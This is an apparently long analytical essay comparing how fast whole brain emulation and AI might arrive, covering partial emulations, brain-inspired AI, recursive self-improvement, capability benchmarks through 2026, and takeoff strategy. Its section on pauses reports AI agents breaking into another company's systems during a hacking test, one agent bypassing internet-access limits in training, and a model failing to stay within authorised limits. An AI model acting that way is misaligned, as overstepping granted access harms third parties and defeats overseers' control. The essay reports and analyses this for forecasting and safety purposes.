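A superintelligent AI might also invent a much faster way to scan brains. Binder doubts it, because any method has to collect petabytes of detail from all over the brain, and no known method can do that in a living brain without damaging it. This is a reasonable guess about physics, but it also assumes that a much more capable mind wouldn't think of a way around the problem.

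### Spare hardware, but a drawn-out arrival

In 2026, biology limits emulation more than computing does. If that remains true and scanning or the update rules are ready last, the conditions for a hardware overhang will be met, although AI companies may be using most of the chips.

Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons, and Binder agree that data and biology are the main obstacles. Their views aren't independent, however, because Schons helped write the 2025 report and Binder relies heavily on it. Hardware could still be ready last if a faithful copy needs far more detail than current models contain.

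After finding the last update rule, the project would still have to test the rules on animals and then scan a person before it could produce an emulated worker. With advanced AI, this might take most of a year. On Schons's dates, the first human model could come ten years or more after the first emulated mouse. Emulation could therefore arrive over months or years even if the decisive discovery took a week.

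The delay doesn't reduce the jump in usefulness, since an emulated mouse can't do a person's job. It might increase it slightly, because chips would keep improving during the tests. Emulating each additional person would require another scan, which would take two to four months by Binder's figures.

The lengths of these delays are much less certain than the order of the steps. Nobody has yet scanned an animal, worked out its update rules and shown that the copy learns as the original did, even for a worm with 300 neurons.

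## Partial emulations, advance warning and brain-inspired AI

Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will have partial results, such as a neuron model that is accurate for a few seconds, a map of one brain region, or a virtual fly that can't learn. The main reply to the argument that emulation will arrive abruptly is that these results will accumulate for decades, so people will see emulation coming and may already be using weaker versions when it arrives.

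Bostrom, who according to Grace thought abrupt progress possible only for AI, seems to have expected something like this. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he writes that the work would probably spill over into neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI first, though he gives no numerical probability. A crude technique would then produce a "distorted human-ish mind", and a copy that kept a person's beliefs, desires and personality would come last.

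That spillover is a problem for the claim that emulation would be slower. If partial emulations are useless, usefulness will jump when the first whole one works. If they are useful, AI companies may well use them before anyone has emulated a person, which would make the transition that follows an AI transition.

### Why research would pass through fragments

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the reply. It defines a partial emulation as anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful. A partial emulation needn't speak or think, and a model of one neuron that stays accurate for a long time would qualify.

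The author concedes that a sudden leap is imaginable, since a team could spend 95% of a project building a scanner, with no brain data until they switch it on and get everything. But researchers will probably spend many years with some parts of the brain working and others missing, because some parts are harder to study and progress on one problem doesn't solve the rest. A mouse's brain is smaller than a person's, the surface of a brain is easier to reach than the middle, and common cells are easier to study than rare ones. Electrical pulses last milliseconds, while changes in gene activity take hours. Some circuits repeat across a whole region, so one good model covers many of them, while others occur only once.

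This is convincing about knowledge but much less so about usefulness. No employer would pay for a perfect model of one region.

An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that partial AI systems should be useful too. Evolution rarely produces something that works only once every component is in place, so human intelligence probably developed gradually, and incomplete versions of general intelligence should also work. The argument is weaker for emulation, because each of our ancestors had a complete brain that suited its body, whereas a half-finished emulation is a fragment of a modern brain.

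AI developers could take one working part of an emulated brain and build a different system around it, whereas employers would need a whole emulated person.

| Partial result | Value to an employer | Value to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of a whole brain, without good cell models | None | Some hints about how the parts fit together |
| The rules by which one kind of neuron learns | None | Possibly a better way to train AI |
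| A piece of cortex that learns | Little | A system to enlarge and train on other data |
| A whole copy that can't form lasting memories | Short tasks at a very high price | Little that language models don't already offer |

We can only guess how much a good neuron model would help AI developers, and it may help less than they hope. You can't learn how to build a mind from a neuron model alone, just as you can't learn how to write a chess program from a transistor. But an emulation project would also be mapping the brain, which is a working example of how to connect neurons.

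### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Some people hope to avoid the hardest biology by building what they can measure, then training the model by adjusting the unknown values until it behaves properly. Researchers have already tuned some recent fly models this way, to perform a task or match a fly's behaviour. The approach is tempting for human brains because recording all the cells of a living one may never be practical.

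The net-harm article objects that training finds a method that works, which needn't be the one the brain uses. There may be many ways to make a model remember a list of words, and passing the test doesn't show that the model does it the human way. The model might behave just like the original person for 30 seconds, then diverge over weeks because it learns by different rules. Training it to imitate the person wouldn't necessarily fix this, since language models imitate people quite well without working like them internally.

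Machine learning could bring forward the first working system and make it less of an emulation. That system would also show AI companies that they can copy parts of a brain, train the rest and get something more capable, and the companies would have no commercial reason to keep the result human.

The author argues that a project couldn't avoid partial emulations by copying a brain blindly, because anyone who can copy a whole brain could already have copied a small piece of cortex, and no realistic project could succeed without testing small models first. This holds even though, in principle, engineers with a scanner that recorded every atom could run a brain while understanding nothing about it.

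Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, also thinks blind copying is impractical. He commented on LessWrong that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it had to simulate every transistor in the chip. The comparison is strongest if a faithful copy needs molecular detail. The estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation is based on models that leave out most of that detail, and nobody knows whether a copy without it would be faithful.

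Another option is to leave out the update rules and copy only the fast electrical activity. This would keep the brain's learning methods away from AI developers, but the copy would be accurate for perhaps half a minute and wrong after ten minutes. The net-harm article guesses that the copy would be about as useful as a language model.

One large project could also do all the work in secret and publish nothing until it had emulated a person. The author doubts that it could stay secret for so many years, since staff leave and take with them the knowledge that something can be done. If the secrecy held, it would prevent spillover into brain-inspired AI but also remove most of the advance warning.

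### Byrnes's exception for wiring diagrams

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a true human emulation would produce dangerous AI capabilities on the way. He makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics, the mapping of a brain's neural connections, and counts some of these projects among the things he's most enthusiastic about.

He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. If so, an AI developer can learn most of what matters about that algorithm from a small sample, without mapping the rest of the cortex. Neuroscientists have been publishing studies of small samples for years.

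Byrnes describes the parts of the brain behind innate drives as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten more groups a year, and at that rate they would need centuries to describe them all. A whole-brain map could show them which groups to study first, though they would still have to do the work themselves. Byrnes hopes to learn how people come to care about each other and use that to design AI that cares about others too.

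The net-harm article accepts that connectomics alone wouldn't produce an emulation, and leaves open whether it would speed up AI. Its disagreement with Byrnes is mainly about trust. AI safety researchers have often accepted a little acceleration of AI in return for safety research, and the article argues that the results have been bad enough for funders to presume against such bargains. Byrnes replies that a bad record justifies scepticism, but that people still have to examine each proposal.

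If Byrnes is right, scanning could advance a long way without much spillover. But that wouldn't make emulation arrive more gradually, because the update rules could still come last.

### If brain-inspired AI comes first

How long before emulation the spillover comes depends on how much AI developers need to learn about the brain. Suppose emulation requires ten discoveries, each equally likely to come at any time in the next 30 years, independently of the others. On average, the last would come after 27.3 years. These numbers are invented for illustration.

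| What AI developers need | Average wait | Average lead over emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of the ten discoveries | 13.6 years | 13.6 years |
| Any eight of the ten | 21.8 years | 5.5 years |
| One particular discovery | 15 years | 12.3 years |

The bottom row also includes a one-in-ten chance that the discovery AI developers need comes last, which leaves no lead. That chance should be higher for the update rules, because they are probably the most valuable part to an AI developer and the last to be ready. But AI developers could use a rough version, since they don't need the system to stay true to somebody's personality. They also wouldn't have to test a mouse and scan a person first.

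A transition to brain-inspired AI could be faster than one to emulations, because the reasons to expect a slow emulation takeoff mostly wouldn't apply. An AI that used the brain's learning methods wouldn't have to reproduce every synapse. If it needed only as much computing power as Carlsmith's middle estimate, 1% of the projected 2026 chip stock could run about 27,000 such AIs (counting only arithmetic), compared with 20 emulations. Developers could also enlarge the system or train it for longer.

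This would be the late, sudden arrival that Shulman and Sandberg warned about, and it would result from a project that people had perhaps supported because they wanted a gradual transition.

Two things would soften the jump. First, a system that learns like a brain would still need time to learn. If it needed 20 years of experience to become a competent adult and ran at 100 times human speed, training it would take about ten weeks, and its developers would probably have to repeat that several times before it worked well. Second, they would be adding the discovery to AI that already does a lot of paid work. If that AI were still improving steadily, a new learning rule might look like one unusually good year of progress. The jump would be largest if AI had stalled because it lacked the very idea that the brain supplied.

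Bostrom disliked the neuromorphic route for a different reason. Programmers could build a working system this way while only partly understanding it, which makes surprises more likely, including about how capable the system is.

### How much AI owes to neuroscience

The evidence so far suggests that little neuroscience carries over into AI. In an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder rates the major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. On a generous count, neuroscience's contribution was about 20% over the whole history of the field, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five.

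Some famous examples of brain-inspired AI also look weaker on inspection. Temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from errors in its own predictions of reward, came from psychology and mathematics. Neuroscientists found a matching dopamine signal in the brain nearly a decade later. Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images, are the best example of neuroscience influencing AI, but they reuse the same connection strengths across the whole image, which is biologically implausible.

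To estimate how much a $100 million emulation research project would speed up AI, Binder multiplies neuroscience's contribution to AI progress by the project's share of a year's relevant neuroscience.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's contribution to AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Project's share of relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

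The central estimate is therefore about a day. The appendix puts the world's annual spending on relevant neuroscience at $2–4 billion in one place and $1–2 billion in another. Using the larger figure would make the effect even smaller.

Binder supports the low estimate by arguing that AI companies and others, who spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research, should be investing heavily in neuroscience if it were a cheap source of progress. Some investors may have started to. According to the net-harm article, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to find the brain's "core algorithm". On Binder's lower figure, that sum is between a quarter and a half of a year's relevant spending. It shows that some investors expect neuroscience to be a cheap source of progress, although investors are often wrong.

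The bigger weakness is the assumption that the past is a good guide. The net-harm article agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience, but attributes this to neuroscience not having advanced far enough to offer much worth taking. Nobody has worked out the full update rules for even one type of neuron, so what AI has borrowed so far is weak evidence of what it would borrow after that discovery.

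Binder does consider a single decisive discovery. Suppose there is a 20% chance per decade that AI turns out to need an idea that neuroscience can supply, and that finding it brings AI forward by five years. On average, neuroscience would then speed AI up by one year per decade, or 10%, the figure in the "high" column. Binder thinks this estimate is generous.

At $1.5 billion a year, a decade of relevant neuroscience costs $15 billion, so a $100 million project is 1/150 of that. If every dollar is equally likely to lead to the idea, the project has about one chance in 750 of finding it. The average acceleration is 2.4 days, but the actual acceleration is almost always zero and very occasionally five years. If research on update rules is ten times as likely per dollar to find the idea, the chance rises to one in 75 and the average to 24 days.

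Also, $100 million wouldn't buy a human emulation. Schons expects one to cost tens of billions, which is more than that calculation's figure for a whole decade of relevant neuroscience. A project of that size would do most of the world's work in the area, and would have a good chance of finding an idea that AI lacks, if the brain does hold one. So the estimate of a day can be right about a small programme that never gets close to an emulation, even if the net-harm article is right about a large one that does.

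### Who would see it coming

Partial results could still make emulation less surprising, even if the jump is just as large. The most obvious public sign would be an emulated mouse that learns and remembers as the original did. A human emulation might follow ten years or more later on Schons's dates, but only two to four months later on Binder's timetable for a project with superintelligent help. Governments could do much more in ten years than in four months, which might leave time only for hearings.

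Progress on the update rules is much harder for outsiders to follow than progress on a scan. Researchers may not know how many rules are missing, and a model can look right for simulated days before it goes wrong. If the rules are the last component to be finished, people will be least able to predict when emulation will arrive at the time they most need to know.

Specialists would know more than the public. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that AI progress might not make world headlines, but developers would constantly watch their performance figures and the rest of the field would notice real breakthroughs. It also expects events that shock the public, as the launch of Sputnik did, well before machines reach human level. Funding might then rise tenfold, or fiftyfold in an all-out arms race. The essay suggests that more people would also work on safety, but a race could still leave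 them less time.

Experts can know about a danger long before anyone in power acts. Byrnes observes that people have been warning about AI since Alan Turing, who died in 1954, and that almost nobody cared until superintelligence seemed close. That is one person's impression, but it suggests counting warning time from when officials start to believe the experts. Officials might believe them sooner after seeing an emulated mouse than after reading a technical paper on synapses, but they might equally respond to the mouse by starting a crash programme of their own.

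The warning would also be mostly about emulation. If an AI company puts a learning rule from a neuroscience paper into its next model, the public sees an ordinary product release. The company might not say where the idea came from, or might not know at first how much it mattered. A government tracking brain scans could see that scientists had mapped 3% of a human brain and reasonably conclude that it had decades left.

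## How fast the AI transition is going

AI companies sell working products and publish figures about them, so people can measure the pace of the AI transition as it happens. But the figures go back only a few years, and the case for a fast AI takeoff is mostly about a later stage, when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

### Software that improves software

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is intellectual work. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

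Researchers now usually call this recursive self-improvement. Roughly, a model at an AI company would think of a change to the training method, write the code, try it on a small network and read the results. The company would put the changes that worked into its next model, which would be better at each of those steps. Unlike an emulation project, this work doesn't require staining tissue or waiting for neurons to mature. The main physical delay is computing time, since training a large model can take months.

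In Bostrom's version, intelligence rises at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. Once AI does the designing, the design effort grows with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Bostrom's model reaches that point in 18 months.

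### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano set out the main alternative in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. His proposed test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

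Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but AI has a larger effect earlier than it would in a fast takeoff, where weak systems achieve little and a strong one then changes everything. He expected a slow takeoff because companies try to make AI useful, and whatever engineers try to improve tends to improve steadily. Christiano argued that humans being far more powerful than chimpanzees, despite their similar brains, isn't a counterexample, because evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful.

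Yudkowsky replied to him in 2021, agreeing that every powerful AI will have a slightly worse predecessor but denying that the predecessor must have much effect. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful plane, but the prototypes weren't just versions of it that flew 80% slower. Similarly, an AI could contain 95% of the necessary ideas and have much less than 10% of the impact. This is close to the argument that emulation will arrive abruptly, except that the missing piece is an idea rather than a scan or update rule.

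So far Christiano's picture fits AI better, because companies have made money from a long series of imperfect models. But continuous progress can still be very fast. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In his full statement, which the news site AInauten carried, he attributes this risk to a "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

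### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that its progress would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, and thinks such an unusual claim needs far better evidence than its supporters have given.

Part of his case is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive, so the industry had to spend far more to keep up that pace. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. Physical limits and bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes would add to it.

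He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

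Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would produce proportionately more intelligent machines. As an example, he suggested that a small difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still available.

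These doubts apply to emulation too. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might drop after the first emulation, because engineers could simplify the model or scan more people. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue all the way to superintelligence. If he is right, both takeoffs would be slower than their proponents expect, and the comparison doesn't obviously change.

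His argument is strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. AI research could run ten times faster for two years, then slow down as he predicts, and still leave governments 20 years behind.

### The record up to late 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

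| Model | Date | ECI | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

The ECI shows one change of pace and no big jump. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's later estimate, from September 2026, is 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra is about 16 points a year. AI Impacts counts ten years of progress at once as a substantial discontinuity, which would be roughly 150 points, while the whole rise from GPT-4 to Astra is 41. An average of many benchmarks can hide jumps in particular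 skills, but the ECI is still evidence against the abrupt arrival of AI that Bostrom thought possible.

METR's growth figures look much more dramatic. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are closer to four months. The horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

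The two measures show different shapes of progress because they use different scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten times as much effective computing (more chips, better algorithms or both) adds about 15 ECI points. This is the pattern Thorstad described, in which exponential growth in inputs produces linear growth in results. But he also wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that kept growing exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, though it is debatable whether it measures intelligence, since going from an eight-hour task to a 16-hour one may require no greater gain in ability than going from one hour to two.

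METR's measure is also nearly at its upper limit. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a later correction reduced some recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as placing Mythos Preview "at the upper end" of what it can measure. So nobody can tell from these figures whether the horizon's growth sped up or slowed down later in 2026.

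Use in the wider economy has grown much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half. The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of its effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

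The date of arrival and the warning time are harder to estimate because they depend on when the transition starts. AI was already useful to some customers in 2023, so anyone who followed these numbers has had more than three years of some kind of warning. But much of the evidence about AI research is inside the companies. Participants in a 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but the organisers concluded that automated AI research could cause a major strategic surprise.

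### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic has built an index to measure how much of its own AI research its model Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

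A modest improvement could produce a rise from 1% to 26% in six months if it carried many tasks over the same threshold. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI judge AI-generated work is risky.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 has more detailed figures.

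| Research task | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate. It also describes interviews about where the ideas behind two models came from. Researchers working on the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an idea began to work well only after the agent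 suggested a change.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, a researcher who would make that trade thinks agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That gain is large but well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey earlier in the year.

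### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The second term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and c, which they put at about 6.5, is how strongly better algorithms raise the ECI. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, and e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

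The ECI rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI went from not helping researchers to making them four times as productive in that time, as Anthropic's survey implies, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. For each point to have added 15%, they would have had to become about 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think e is rising.

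However, the conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and the table shows how the threshold changes under those estimates, with everything else held the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per extra ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough, but a twofold gain would not, since it comes to only about 4% per point. Twofold is probably closer to the truth. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Research also depends on computing, so total research effort rises by less than people's productivity does. The conclusion therefore looks right up to mid-2026, but the margin could be small.

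METR researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a note on it that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). Todd thinks researchers are noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

A spurt could also end, again because of Amdahl's law. If AI makes only one part of training more efficient, the other parts soon account for nearly all the cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a version of this problem at Anthropic, where people now have so much AI-written code to review that reviewing it holds up the work.

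Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies another limit: the time each cycle of the loop takes. He shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless this interval shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the designers were. The improvements could still get much bigger with each generation, so growth could be faster than exponential.

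Experiments on small systems haven't shown runaway self-improvement either. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a model edited the numbers that store what it has learned and raised its score on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began from the original model, so the gains didn't build on each other. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field from September, found some systems that had improved their own process for making improvements, in limited settings, but no reliable acceleration.

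### Setting the AI record beside emulation

The measurements so far cover only the approach to human-level AI research, when people still choose the goals and supply most of the ideas, and not a takeoff in Bostrom's sense. We can't infer from a steady 15 points a year before that stage whether the next stage will take months or decades. It might be short. The magazine Exame, in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (September 2026), describes a paper by more than 20 researchers, who tentatively extrapolate that AI will be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

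Emulation has no comparable record. An index of the useful work done by emulated people would stay at zero until the first emulation worked, and that smooth record would not help predict the jump. Scanning is getting measurably cheaper and fly models measurably more accurate, but nobody knows how to convert these improvements into ECI points or hours of work.

The records are also hard to compare because AI companies have had enormous budgets and hundreds of millions of customers, while fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Steady investment may explain much of AI's smooth progress. If companies had spent as much on emulation, it might have arrived sooner, but customers would still have had no partly finished emulations to put to work.

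### Pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies have some control over how fast they go. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

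In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 18 November. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned.

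Pauses this short barely affect the trend. Even if all progress had stopped everywhere for two weeks, the ECI would have fallen only about 0.6 of a point behind its trend, less than the difference between some neighbouring models. A year-long pause would put it about 15 points behind, but a company that stopped alone would mostly give its lead to a competitor. Anthropic made this last point in June 2026, when it proposed a way for companies in several countries to slow down together and check that the others had done so. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for coordinated slowdowns to allow more time for safety work.

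Other people can slow AI down without intending to make it safer. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies can also change what their researchers do. At OpenAI, the recorded time spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and it rose faster after the Hugging Face attack. Over the same period, OpenAI's agents were getting better at the rest of the research.

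## What the comparison means for strategy

Bostrom listed a slower takeoff as a benefit of emulation, but he also saw a drawback. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises his chapter, a slower takeoff may give people better control over what happens, but it also makes a multipolar outcome more likely, which seems bad. In a multipolar outcome, many actors still hold power after the transition, rather than a single decision-maker (a singleton).

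### Whether slower is better

A slow takeoff gives both regulators and rivals more time to act. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one. If its takeoff lasts three months, it finishes before its rival has started, and could perhaps stop anyone else from following. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival has nine and a half years to spy, copy or catch up, and several projects will probably still be powerful at the end.

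Competition between developers could cancel much of the benefit of the extra time. A company that stops for a year of safety tests loses a year of sales and can't make its competitors stop too. Salamon worries about a longer process, in which owners learn to engineer job skills separately from the rest of a human personality, and competition removes the parts of the personality that earn nothing. A singleton could forbid that, but nobody could correct a singleton that was cruel or mistaken. The value of a slow takeoff therefore depends partly on how much you trust whoever is likely to be ahead.

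Bostrom's discussion of spare hardware contains the same conflict, though he thought more hardware was bad on balance. He expected a large overhang to make the intelligence explosion faster, and he counted the higher chance of a singleton as a benefit. But people would have less time to respond and would find it harder to limit how much computing power an AI could reach. Small projects would also be more likely to succeed, and he expected them to care less about safety.

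Delay also harms people alive now who might die before the benefits arrive. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose a transition that went well would prevent nearly all of those deaths. For someone who cares only about people alive today, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A one-year delay that reduced the risk from 30% to 29% would be worthwhile, but a fifty-year delay would not be, even if it removed the whole 30%. Grace adds that people with this view should become cautious again once there is a modest chance of greatly extending their lives by other means.

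### Human motives and familiar minds

Emulation could be safer than AI without being slower. Besides a slower transition, Bostrom listed two putative benefits of emulations, which are that they would inherit human values and that people have a better understanding of how they would perform than of how AI would.

He had doubts about the first because a copy might need to be more accurate to keep the original's values than to do the original's job, and because people often aren't very nice anyway.

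Eth (2017) is more hopeful in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Programmers who build an AI from scratch would have to specify values such as fairness in a form the machine could use, whereas a copied person would already have them. Eth expects small copying errors to be tolerable, because brains cope well with small disturbances, and thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could screen copies for antisocial tendencies.

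Binder thinks the copy could quite possibly be, in effect, drunk or insane. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep all change how people feel or learn. So Eth may be right about errors in a brain's fast electrical activity but wrong about errors in its update rules. A psychiatrist who interviewed the copy in its first week could miss a fault that took months to change the copy's character.

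As for performance, Bostrom noted that people would understand modified emulations less well than faithful ones, and that programmers could design an AI to be easy to understand. The second point looks weaker now than in 2014, because companies train their models instead of designing each part, and those models still surprise them. Binder replies that developers can see much more inside a language model than inside a person, and have put far more effort into testing it. But an emulation is software too, so its owners could record every neuron, though they would have much less practice at interpreting the recordings.

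These faults don't settle the matter, because emulations need only be safer than the alternatives, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out. Still, an emulation should be compared with a person who can copy themselves and may be under great pressure to use the copies. Binder doubts that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

### Surviving two transitions

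If emulation comes first, superhuman AI may still follow as a second transition. Eth reports this as Bostrom's main argument for preferring AI first. De novo AI isn't limited by the brain's design, so it will eventually be the more powerful technology, and somebody will probably build it. Starting with emulation would therefore expose people to the dangers of both transitions instead of only those of AI.

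Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe in the emulation transition, *b* the risk in the AI transition that follows it, and *c* the risk if AI comes first. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − a)(1 − b) > 1 − c,

which is the same as

b < (c − a)/(1 − a).

Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 30% risk if it comes first and that emulation carries a 10% risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if the later transition to AI carries a risk below 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, so emulations would have to make AI about a quarter less dangerous. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in the second transition for other invented values.

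| Risk if AI comes first | Emulation risk 5% | Emulation risk 10% | Emulation risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 50% |

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous needs only a small improvement to prefer emulation first, but someone who puts the risk at 10% needs a large one. This fits Bostrom's advice that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about humans learning to control superintelligent AI.

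The inequality assumes that people who aim for emulation get it, when they might get brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose the risk is 10% from emulation, 15% from the second transition, and 40% from brain-inspired AI. The chance of getting through safely is then 76.5% with emulation, 60% with brain-inspired AI, and 70% with ordinary AI. Aiming for emulation is safer than aiming for ordinary AI only if it succeeds at least 61% of the time. Eth accepts this condition, and supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't raise the chance that brain-inspired AI comes first.

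### Whether emulations would make AI safer

Eth thinks the first transition would be fairly mild, because there were already seven billion beings with human-level intelligence in 2017 and none of them had taken over the world. This is some reassurance about a single emulation, but an emulation could be copied ten thousand times, and a human can't be.

Bostrom gave several reasons why the second transition might be safer than an AI transition in today's world. It should be less explosive, because the new AI would arrive among minds that are already fast and numerous. The AI would probably be easier to control, because the people in charge of it would be closer to it in ability. The leading emulation project might also keep a long enough lead to develop AI without much pressure from rivals.

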